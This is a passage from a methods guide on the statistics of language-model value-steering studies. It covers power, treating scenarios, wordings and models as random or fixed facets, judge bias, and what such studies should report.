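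A few hundred scenarios can be more than enough for a steering study or far too few, depending on the claim. The table applies the invented study's components to 300 scenarios, with one steered response per method in each scenario and one unsteered response where the claim needs it.

| Claim and design | Power with 300 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.10, own wording for each scenario | 93% |
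| Average effect of 0.10, one wording for all scenarios | 41% |
| Average effect of 0.10, own wordings, but only ten scenario families with a correlation of 0.74 | 38% |
| Difference of 0.05 between two methods, wording left aside | 46% |

The older textbook rule of 30 does worse. Thirty scenarios with ten shared wordings also make 300 pairs, but they would detect an average effect of 0.10 only 55% of the time. Thirty is still plenty for a large and consistent effect.

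Any such rule has to apply to each claim separately. Bowyer and colleagues point out that FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three.

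## To which other scenarios and models does a result extend?

The calculations so far assume that the tested scenarios are a fair sample of the scenarios a claim covers. How far a result extends depends on which larger sets of scenarios and models the tested ones were sampled from.

### The questions in the test and others like them

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The right formula depends on which of the two a study is estimating. Keller and colleagues compared several formulas using results from 22 language models on three tests of science, reasoning and multilingual knowledge.

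The usual standard error gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy, but its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they allow for a different choice of questions when the questions are fixed. The naive analysis of 1,000 responses makes the opposite mistake, giving intervals that are too narrow, also because its formula doesn't match the claim.

Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, which adapts the mixed models described earlier to right-or-wrong answers. In its simplest form, it is

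log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

where p is the probability of a correct answer. The difficulties are random draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and generalized accuracy is the average of p over that distribution. This method gave similar estimates of accuracy to the simpler ones, with narrower intervals, but it needs more assumptions.

According to NIST, the models averaged about 83% on two of the reasoning tasks, but the variation in their results came from different sources. On a task about simple tables, results were fairly consistent for each question but varied a lot between questions. On a task about logical fallacies, the pattern was reversed. Adding questions would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the first task, while repeating each question more times would help relatively more on the second.

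Measuring steering effects in log-odds can also make them easier to predict in new scenarios. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing the target value in every scenario. The probability of choosing that value would rise from 50% to 73% in one scenario, but only from 90% to 96% in another. This difference looks like a scenario-by-steering interaction when measured in percentage points, but there is no interaction in log-odds, so a researcher could predict the effect in a new scenario from its starting probability.

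No formula can determine which questions count as similar. The mixed model estimates the spread of difficulty from the questions in the test and assumes that questions outside it follow the same distribution. Human judgment isn't a dependable guide either. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the AI models tested.

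### Hand-picked scenarios

Liscio and colleagues wrote their ten scenarios themselves. They couldn't have drawn them at random, since nobody has a list of every conflict between self-direction and security. The main argument for treating scenarios as a fixed facet is that a random-effects model assumes they were sampled at random. Since they weren't, on this argument the results apply only to the scenarios tested.

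The argument for treating scenarios as random is that few people would read a steering paper to learn about ten particular dilemmas. Westfall and colleagues make a similar point about nouns and verbs, where researchers usually care about the category and not the particular words.

Tal Yarkoni, one of Westfall's co-authors, extended this argument to all of psychology in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalize beyond the ones they used. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly increase the false positive rate, and that the broad claims psychologists make often have no meaningful connection to the statistics behind them. He considers this mismatch a major cause of psychology's replication crisis.

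One reply is that many experiments test a theory's prediction rather than estimate an average over a population. If someone claims that steering never fades during a conversation, one well-documented case of fading refutes the claim, however the researchers chose the scenario. This is a good defence of small studies that look for counterexamples, but it doesn't support a claim that steering usually works, because that is a claim about a population.

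Another objection is that if researchers treated scenarios, wordings, judges, languages and models all as random facets, a study with a few levels of each would hardly ever reach a firm conclusion. But researchers can also resolve the mismatch by narrowing the claim. A paper that claims an effect "in these ten dilemmas, with this instruction" can treat the dilemmas and the instruction as fixed.

The lack of random sampling of scenarios is a real problem, but when a claim covers new scenarios, it is a bigger problem for an analysis that treats scenarios as fixed than for one that treats them as random. The fixed analysis assumes that the choice of scenarios adds no error. Treating scenarios as random gives a larger standard error, but even that is best seen as a minimum, because it reflects only the variety among the scenarios the researchers thought of. If these resemble one another more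 than the untested ones do, the true uncertainty is larger.

Choosing scenarios from a larger pool also lets researchers influence the result, a concern that *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* raises about experiments on spoken words. It mentions a more defensible kind of selection, a shortened personality test that psychologists have validated against the full version. Steering researchers could similarly run 500 scenarios once and check whether a subset of 50 gives the same results. They would have to repeat the check for each new model or steering method, because the subset might no longer represent the full set.

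### Scenarios written by a language model

Language models can generate scenarios so easily that their number stops being a constraint. In the largest example, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used over 410,000 generated requests to look for contradictions and gaps in model specs, the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. Each request forces a model to trade one value off against another. In one, a user who is about to present to the board wants a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

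Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had a model write a request for each pair. They then had two more versions of each request written, one with the user clearly leaning toward each value. Of the resulting requests, up to 450,000 in total, over 410,000 remained after they removed refusals and incomplete texts.

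Zhang and colleagues analyzed how similar the texts were and found that at least 150,000 requests either dealt with entirely different topics or expressed different opinions on similar ones. The set therefore consists of about 150,000 small scenario families.

This is still a very large number of scenarios, but they cover few of the possible conflicts between values. A list of 3,307 values contains 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 pairs, or about 5.5 million, and the set includes at most 2.7% of them. All of the scenarios are requests to a chatbot, so they do not show how an AI agent would weigh the same values during a long task. Because the pairs are chosen at random, rare combinations of values are as likely to appear as the ones people face every day.

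#### One author with a recognisable style

Zhang and colleagues noticed that each model's scenarios had a distinct style and tended towards certain topics, so they split the generation about equally between Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Most generated sets come from a single model, so researchers can't tell how much the results depend on that model.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that researchers tested a steering method on all 410,000 requests, and its effect had a standard deviation of 0.2 between scenarios. If versions of the same request were as strongly correlated as the mathematics problems in Qiu's study, the set would be equivalent to about 180,000 independent scenarios, and the standard error due to scenarios would be about 0.0005. Now suppose the average effect also differed between generating models, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Using three generating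 models would add a standard error of 0.05/√3 = 0.029, about sixty times as much, and more requests from the same three models wouldn't reduce it.

#### Filters that keep disagreement

ConflictScope is designed to find scenarios on which models disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured how such a filter changes the results. They scored the responses of twelve models from 0 to 6 for how strongly each favoured a value, and kept scenarios where the standard deviation between models was at least 1.5 for one of the two values. Three language models then judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's spec. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 scenarios, and a response fails if the majority verdict is anything other than "compliant".

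| Scenarios | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the generated set | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The filter suited its purpose because scenarios where all five models fail often point to a problem in the spec itself. But treating the last row as the typical failure rate would overestimate that rate more than threefold.

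Even removing near-duplicates changes the population that the scenarios represent. Zhang and colleagues selected scenarios as far apart as possible in meaning, with extra weight on disagreement, a method that deliberately keeps unusual ones. This improves coverage, but a set spread evenly over all topics isn't a random sample of what people ask. To estimate an average for real use, researchers would have to weight each topic by how often it comes up.

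### Why answer format is better treated as fixed

Two studies suggest that how researchers ask for an answer can matter more than small changes to the scenario. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, since rerunning the same text gave different verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model.

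The study then varied the protocol, or the structure of the task. Under the standard protocol, the model gave a verdict and then an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, another moved the same instructions into the system prompt, and a third gave the model only the story and let it respond freely. Across 1,200 texts, agreement between structured protocols was 67.6%. Only 35.7% of the combinations of model and text had the same verdict under all three alternatives.

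These figures somewhat overstate the problem for typical posts. The 1,200 texts were split equally among four verdicts, but 55.6% of verdicts in the full data were "other at fault", the most stable of the four. Across all four protocols, 40.5% of "other at fault" verdicts changed, compared with about 80% for each of the other three. Weighting the verdicts by how common they are lowers the overall rate of change from about 71%, but still leaves it at 58%.

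Models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of verdicts under the standard protocol but in 9.2% when they responded freely. The rate fell partly because models responding freely often gave no verdict. Among verdict changes that reversed whether the narrator was to blame, about four out of five cleared the narrator.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found a similar problem with opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked five models for the full text of an answer instead of its label. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. They also retested a published finding about models' preferences between outcomes, such as saving ten lives in one country or another. The finding didn't replicate when the model could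 express indifference. A forced choice can make a very weak or absent preference look firm.

It is better to fix the format than to treat it as another random facet and average over several. Paraphrases of an instruction are interchangeable, but a forced choice and a page of free advice are different tasks, and people who rely on the results usually care about one of them. The average of 38.2% and 9.2% is 23.7%, which describes neither. There are also too few common formats to estimate a variance from. Researchers should test the format that matches the intended use, such as written advice for a product that gives written advice, and report any others separately.

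Both studies measured verdicts and opinions, not steering effects. To find out whether steering works better in one format than another, researchers would have to test models with and without steering in each format.

### Other models

A scenario that is difficult for one model may be easy for another. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EVA-Bench* for voice agents, which handle spoken requests such as rebooking a flight. They tested four agents on 213 scenarios, with five attempts at each. For 22 combinations of measure and subject area, they split the variance of single scores into parts due to the scenario, the model, the model-by-scenario interaction and everything else.

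The interaction was statistically significant in all 22 cases and accounted for 4% to 18% of the variance, with a median of 11%. Differences between scenarios that were common to all four agents accounted for a median of only 8%. So a pilot study on one model may not predict well which scenarios will be difficult for another. If the same is true of steering, the pilot's estimate of Vs might not apply to the other model either.

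For a claim about models in general, however, the interaction matters much less than the overall differences between models. Take the rate at which the agents completed IT support tasks. Dividing each share of the variance by its number of separate draws gives its contribution to the error variance of the overall average:

| Source | Share of variance in a single score | Separate draws | Contribution |
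|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 20.5% | 4 | 5.13 |
| Scenarios | 18.6% | 80 | 0.23 |
| Model-by-scenario | 14.3% | 320 | 0.04 |
| Residual | 46.6% | 1,600 | 0.03 |

Models account for 94% of the total error variance. Doubling the number of agents would therefore nearly halve that variance, while doubling the number of scenarios would hardly make the average more precise as an estimate for voice agents in general. The scores measure task completion, and the 20.5% is a rough estimate because there are only four agents.

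Rankings of models can also depend on the choice of test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed 60,112 safety results and found that the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 1.9% of the variance, compared with 1.5% for general differences between models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that interactions between models and benchmarks or single questions were among the largest sources of variance in reasoning tests. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 0.6%.

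#### Steering methods that don't transfer

Da Silva and colleagues tested steering methods on up to 36 models and found that a method's effect can vary a lot between models. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more truthful by contrasting a model's final layer with an earlier one. The original DoLa results covered only first-generation Llama models. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised the score of Llama 7B from 0.41 to 0.52, but it raised Llama 2 7B only from 0.43 to 0.44 and lowered Qwen 2 72B from 0.63 to 0.46.

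Function vectors are another method, meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. With default settings, they reached at least 90% of the performance of five worked examples in only 20% of model-task combinations. Choosing the best settings for each combination raised this to 52%, an optimistic figure because it depends on a separate search every time. Da Silva and colleagues compared model features, such as number of layers and vocabulary size, but found no pattern that explained where the methods failed.

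Neither method steers values, so this is indirect evidence. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct and somewhat more encouraging evidence from three small models steered toward workplace values such as integrity and innovation. Each of its 800 test scenarios involved several relevant values, and a response counted as a success only if a judge found that it complied with all of them. Without steering, the models succeeded in 61% to 64% of scenarios. The table shows how much steering changed these success rates, in percentage points, with a t interval for the average change across models.

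| Comparison | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 mini | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lists the values | +6.6 | +8.2 | −1.1 | +4.6 | −7.8 to 16.9 |
| Activation steering | +1.6 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +2.8 | −1.1 to 6.7 |
| Both together | +8.8 | +11.3 | +11.0 | +10.4 | 7.0 to 13.8 |
| Both together, compared with the prompt alone | +2.2 | +3.1 | +12.1 | +5.8 | −7.8 to 19.4 |

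Three models leave only 2 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96. With 1.96, the interval for activation steering alone would be 1.0 to 4.6, which would make the effect look dependable across models. Combining the prompt with steering has such similar effects on all three models that even the wide interval excludes zero. Adding steering to the prompt helped every model, as Mittal and colleagues emphasise, but most of the average gain comes from Phi. If adding steering were as likely to hurt a model as to help it, all three would still improve one time in eight.

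With three models, the interval extends 2.48 standard deviations to either side of the average. With five models it extends 1.24, and with ten 0.72. Going from three models to five therefore halves the width of the interval, and few other changes to a study could do that with so little extra work.

#### Models from the same family

The t interval treats the models as independent draws, but models often share an architecture, training data or a developer. To account for this, *AI Cartography* (2026) analyzes benchmark scores with separate variance components for a model's architecture and generation, its contributor, and how it was tuned and deployed. Two fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model then share the architecture and generation component, so they don't count as two separate architectures.

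Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models from only four companies, with five each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google and xAI. For most values, models from different companies clearly differed. For example, Claude models consistently prioritized ethical responsibility, while Gemini prioritized emotional depth. In the extreme case where all models from the same company behaved identically, the average over the twelve would be only as precise as an average over 144 / (5² + 5² + 1² + 1²) = 2.8 independent models. Mittal and colleagues' three models come from three different developers, so they may well provide more independent evidence than three sizes of one model would.

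Activation steering requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers test it on models with public weights, often small ones. Testing a larger and more varied set of these gives a better estimate of the average result for such models, but it doesn't show how the method would work on a company's closed model. The sample also can't include future models, and the change in DoLa's results between two generations of Llama shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Unless a study includes many unrelated models, it is usually better to treat the models as fixed and limit the claims to the exact versions tested, identified by name.

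### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Everything above concerns reliability, which is how much a result would change with other scenarios, formats or models. A very reliable result can still be invalid if the score doesn't measure the intended value.

The judge in the earlier example, which mistakes confident language for support for autonomy, might add 0.05 to the measured steering effect in every scenario of the invented study. The average would then rise from 0.10 to 0.15, but the standard error would stay at 0.071 because a constant error adds no variance. Testing more scenarios would narrow the interval without removing this error.

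A shared bias can increase the reliability coefficients. For example, if true steerability has a variance of 0.01 between models and the relative error variance is 0.005, the generalizability coefficient is 0.01 / 0.015 = 0.67. If steering also makes some models much more confident than others, and the judge's bias adds an unrelated variance of 0.01 between models, the coefficient rises to 0.02 / 0.025 = 0.80, although half of the apparent variance between models now has nothing to do with autonomy. Adding judges with the same bias would raise the coefficient further.

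This risk is greatest when one language model has several roles. Mittal and colleagues used the same judge to select the examples from which they built their steering vectors and to score the results. If that judge gives high scores to responses that merely mention a value, the vectors may steer the models toward mentioning values. When Mittal and colleagues rescored twelve of their runs with a second judge, the main comparisons kept the same direction. A quirk of the first judge is therefore a less likely explanation, but both judges could share a bias. The two people who labelled a sample of responses agreed with each other even less than with the judge, so their labels can't settle whether the judges share a bias.

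In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 4 Opus wrote about a third of the scenarios, wrote the scoring scales for all of them, and was one of the twelve models tested. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided part of this problem by not testing the model that had edited their scenarios.

Bogavelli and colleagues tested their judge's reliability by running it three times on each conversation, and its validity by comparing its ratings with those of trained linguists. On all four measures, the judge agreed with the linguists about as well as the linguists agreed with one another, or better. The repeated runs alone couldn't have shown this, because a judge with a consistent bias would also give similar ratings each time.

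## How should a steering study be designed and reported?

Researchers should decide what they want to claim before writing any scenarios, because the claim determines which facets are random and therefore how many scenarios and wordings they need.

### 1. State the claim and its universe

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, also starts by writing down the type of claim and its limits. The researchers in the invented study might write:

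> Prompting one named model version toward autonomy raises its autonomy score, on average, when adults ask for written advice on dilemmas between autonomy and security in work, housing or money. This claim also applies to other dilemmas of this kind and other wordings of the instruction.

Scenarios and wordings are then random factors, while the model and the answer format are fixed. The claim excludes medical decisions, so nobody can add them to the conclusion later.

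Lin recommends publicly registering the plan twice, before developing the measure and again before the main experiment. In a steering study, the second registration would come after the pilot, when the researchers know how many scenarios they need. It should name one or a few main comparisons and label everything else exploratory.

### 2. Write or sample the scenarios

Researchers can cover the universe of situations in a claim by listing the kinds of situation and writing the same number of scenarios for each, or by drawing at random from a large pool. For instance, they could take one version of each request that fits the claim from Zhang and colleagues' 410,000 generated requests. Either way, they should record each scenario's template, source and author so they can later tell which scenarios belong to the same family.

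Researchers should then check the scenarios before the model answers them. For *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), two people and a language model checked 300 test scenarios. A scenario passed only if it matched its topic, was neutral between its two options and described a realistic dilemma. The study also had 65 people in Vietnam answer both ordinary survey questions and matching scenarios. Their survey answers were significantly related to their scenario answers for six of ten topics. The scenarios for the other four topics may also be sound, since the sample was small, but a scenario that looks relevant doesn't necessarily measure the intended value.

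### 3. Tune on separate scenarios

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people usually tune the strength of activation steering ad hoc. Too little steering has no real effect, and too much makes the output worse. Researchers therefore have to do some tuning, and they should use separate scenarios for it. They should set aside whole families of related scenarios for testing, because a variant of a tuning scenario isn't a new test.

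Ye and colleagues had reported the best score from a search over settings. To check their main comparisons, they chose the layers and strength on one set of questions, tested them on another, and repeated this for five random splits. The better ways of building a steering vector still beat the baseline by 0.20 to 0.41, depending on the model and method, and every interval excluded zero. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses a stricter rule for tests in other languages, fixing one strength per method beforehand.

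Tuning is also a good time to look for shortcuts. If the model answers by choosing the label A or B, steering may simply make one label more likely. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends plotting how often each label appears before and after steering, and comparing the steering vector with a baseline that raises the label's probability directly.

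### 4. Run a crossed pilot

In the pilot, researchers try every wording on every scenario and collect at least two pairs of responses for each combination. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, which takes 450 calls to the model. A steering study needs twice as many responses, 900 in 450 pairs. Messing's bare minimum is 30 items, two wordings and three repeats.

The pilot should use the same model and scoring method as the main study. In Messing's simulations, planning a study of a noisy model with variance components from a more consistent one gave errors of 55% to 59%, and the reverse gave errors of 127% to 154%. In real data about political texts, using one judge instead of three raised the variance of the average by 23% when judges rated texts from 1 to 5, but by 101% when they compared two texts.

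### 5. Estimate the components

In the R package lme4, researchers can write the mixed model for steering effects in one line:

```
effect ~ 1 + (1 | scenario) + (1 | wording) + (1 | scenario:wording)
```

Each row of the data holds one steering effect.

- `1` is the average steering effect.
- `(1 | scenario)` allows steering to work better in some scenarios than in others. Its variance is Vs.
- `(1 | wording)` allows some wordings to work better across all scenarios. Its variance is Vw.
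- `(1 | scenario:wording)` allows particular combinations to work unusually well or badly. Its variance is Vsw.
- The software adds the residual automatically. Its variance is Ve.

If the scenarios come in families, `(1 | family)` separates the variance between families from the variance within them.

Each row needs its own unsteered response. If all the wordings of a scenario share one set of unsteered responses, a chance error in that set shifts all of the scenario's effects in the same direction and makes Vs look larger.

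Standard example code can mislead researchers who analyse steered and unsteered scores separately. Lin's sample code gives each item its own baseline but assumes that the experimental condition has the same effect on every item. Lin notes that varying effects may be needed if the condition changes within items. It always does in a steering study, because each scenario appears with and without steering. Leaving out the varying effects would give the invented study a standard error of about 0.015 instead of 0.071, which is as misleading as treating all 1,000 effects as independent.

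### 6. Choose a design without trusting the pilot too much

A small pilot gives only an imprecise estimate of how much steering effects vary between scenarios. The table assumes that scenario effects are normally distributed and that the pilot measures each one without error. The last two columns are for a pilot that estimates Vs at 0.04, followed by a main study with ten wordings and one pair per combination. The target is 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10.

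| Scenarios in the pilot | 95% interval for Vs, as a multiple of the estimate | 95% interval for Vs | Scenarios needed in the main study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.019 to 0.133 | 39 to 151 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 0.025 to 0.072 | 46 to 91 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 0.031 to 0.054 | 51 to 74 |

With ten scenarios, the upper limit for Vs is seven times the lower one. The required number of scenarios would be uncertain by the same factor if scenarios were the only source of error. Because part of the error comes from other sources, it is uncertain by a factor of about four here. A pilot of 100 scenarios would give a fairly precise estimate, but it would be larger than the study being planned.

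Results from real pilots also vary by chance. In the invented study, a pilot of the size Messing suggests would typically place Vs between 0.02 and 0.09.

Messing tested whether a small pilot can predict a full run's error variance by taking 30 texts and three wordings from a run with 150 texts and five wordings. The prediction was within 5.8% when judges compared texts, but 25.5% too low when they rated them. Messing therefore treats such predictions as accurate to within 20% to 30%. That seems optimistic for Vs, because two tests are too few to show how much pilots vary, and both pilots were part of the data they predicted.

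The pilot is even less informative about wording. In the invented study, Vw is 0.0025, and a pilot of 30 scenarios with three wordings and five pairs each would estimate it with a standard error of about 0.004. Using eight wordings with two pairs each would reduce the standard error to about 0.003 and require 480 pairs instead of 450. Neither pilot could distinguish Vw from zero, so an estimate of zero would not justify using a single wording in the main study. Researchers should use about ten wordings or limit their claims to the wordings they test.

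A cautious plan uses a value of Vs above the pilot estimate, such as an 80% upper limit, which would be at least as large as the true Vs in 80% of pilots. With a 30-scenario pilot, this limit is 1.29 times the estimate, and the main study would need 71 scenarios instead of 60. With a ten-scenario pilot, the limit is 1.67 times the estimate, and the main study would need 86. A Bayesian model makes such planning easier because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains, it can give a distribution of plausible variances instead of a single estimate. Researchers can then calculate how many scenarios each variance would require and see how often a planned number would be enough.

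Researchers can also start with 60 scenarios, estimate Vs again from the new data and add more scenarios if necessary. Lin similarly suggests continuing repeated runs until the confidence interval is as narrow as planned. For an effect of 0.10, a suitable target is 0.07 either side of the average. The decision to stop must depend only on the interval's width. If researchers checked repeatedly and stopped as soon as the result was significant, they would get far more than 5% false positives.

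The pilot scenarios can count toward the total if the researchers used the pilot only to choose the sample sizes and changed nothing else afterwards. If they adjusted the instruction or the steering strength, they need new data.

### 7. Run steered and unsteered responses together

Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. If a team collected all its unsteered responses in March and its steered ones in June, an update in between could look like a steering effect. Running both conditions in random order over the same period avoids this. Lin also recommends saving the exact prompts, the raw responses, the model version and the dates, and reporting the planned analysis even if a different one turns out better.

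### Where published advice conflicts

Messing treats models as fixed, while Kishore treats them as fixed or random depending on the claim. Lin considers results from fewer than five models essentially descriptive, and suggests having at least 20 before estimating how much models vary. They disagree partly because the models have different roles. Kishore's models are raters, as are those in Messing's safety example, and researchers choose raters much as they choose instruments. Lin mainly considers models as the subjects of a study, and people often want to generalize about subjects. In practice, all three views imply that a steering study with up to four models should name them and make no claims about others.

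Messing's formula treats models as fixed but adds a term for differences between them when averaging over several. In simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the average for a fixed panel of judges 99% to 100% of the time, so they are wider than necessary for a claim about named models.

Advice on repeated runs varies more, but the sources address different situations. In Kishore's simulated data, extra runs were the least efficient way to spend a budget when compared with extra wordings and models at the same cost per rating. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs for checking whether a fixed set of questions gives stable scores, where adding questions isn't an option. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which is mostly about benchmarks that already have a set list of questions, recommends sampling several answers per question when a model reasons before answering.

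Steering researchers can usually write more scenarios, so Kishore's advice suits them better. Repeated samples are still worth collecting in the pilot, where they separate Vsw from Ve, and in any study that aims to show which scenarios steering makes worse.

Researchers also disagree about how elaborate the analysis should be. Anthropic recommends reporting a standard error across questions, clustered if the questions are related. Bowyer and colleagues object that confidence intervals built from these standard errors are too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. Messing and Kishore use mixed models because a standard error from a single prompt leaves out variation between prompts. Correcting for a small sample doesn't account for untested wordings, and ten scenarios are too few to be informative even with a mixed model.

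Lin notes that when groups are equal in size, analysing one average per group is equivalent to fitting a multilevel model. For a balanced steering study with fixed wordings, researchers can therefore average the effects within each scenario and calculate a t interval from those averages. This method is easy to check and loses no information about the average effect. If the claim covers other wordings, or if many responses are missing, a multilevel model is better.

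### What to report

At a minimum, readers need:

- the claim, with each facet marked as random or fixed
- the numbers of scenarios, scenario families, wordings, samples per combination and models, with exact model versions
- who or what wrote the scenarios, which ones the researchers dropped and why, and which they used for tuning
- the average steering effect with its interval, and the unit that the researchers resampled or treated as independent
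- the standard deviation of the effect across scenarios, with chance variation removed
- the share of scenarios in which steering had the opposite of its intended effect, and the number of pairs behind each result
- a data file with the scenario, family, wording, condition and score of every response

Messing's checklist has three levels. The lowest covers the prompt text, model, temperature and number of repeats, while variance components appear only at the highest. That order doesn't suit a claim about new scenarios, because such a claim depends more on Vs than on the temperature. Kishore's checklist includes every variance component with its interval, and the rate of unusable responses. Neither checklist includes the share of reversals, since both are for studies that score texts rather than ones that try to change a model's behaviour.

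A study can name the resampled unit in a sentence or two. *GYROval* states that its intervals come from resampling 225 short scenarios, assume these scenarios represent a wider set, and don't cover changes in prompt wording. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents that work in a command line, counted only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. Those intervals didn't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

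The data file lets other researchers correct an analysis without repeating the experiment. They can group the scenarios differently, look for clusters of reversals, or use the variance components to plan their own study.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose that steering lowered the measured score in three of the invented study's ten scenarios. A careless abstract might say:

> Prompt steering reliably makes language models favour autonomy over security (n = 1,000, p < 0.001).

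The study tested one model, so "language models" is too broad. "Reliably" is wrong if steering backfired in three scenarios, and the 1,000 pairs of responses came from only ten dilemmas. This version matches the evidence:

> In ten dilemmas about autonomy and security, four wordings of an instruction raised one model's autonomy score by an average of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval for these dilemmas and wordings: 0.07 to 0.13). The effect varied across dilemmas, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and was negative in three. For other dilemmas and wordings of this kind, the interval for the average is −0.06 to 0.26, so the average effect could be zero.

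The published version would also give the model's exact name and version. It shouldn't report that steering backfires in 30% of such dilemmas, because three reversals in ten give a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%.

If a follow-up with 71 dilemmas, ten wordings and one pair per combination found the same average, the interval for other dilemmas and wordings would be about 0.03 to 0.17. The researchers could then claim that the instruction works on average in dilemmas of this kind, but only for the model they tested.
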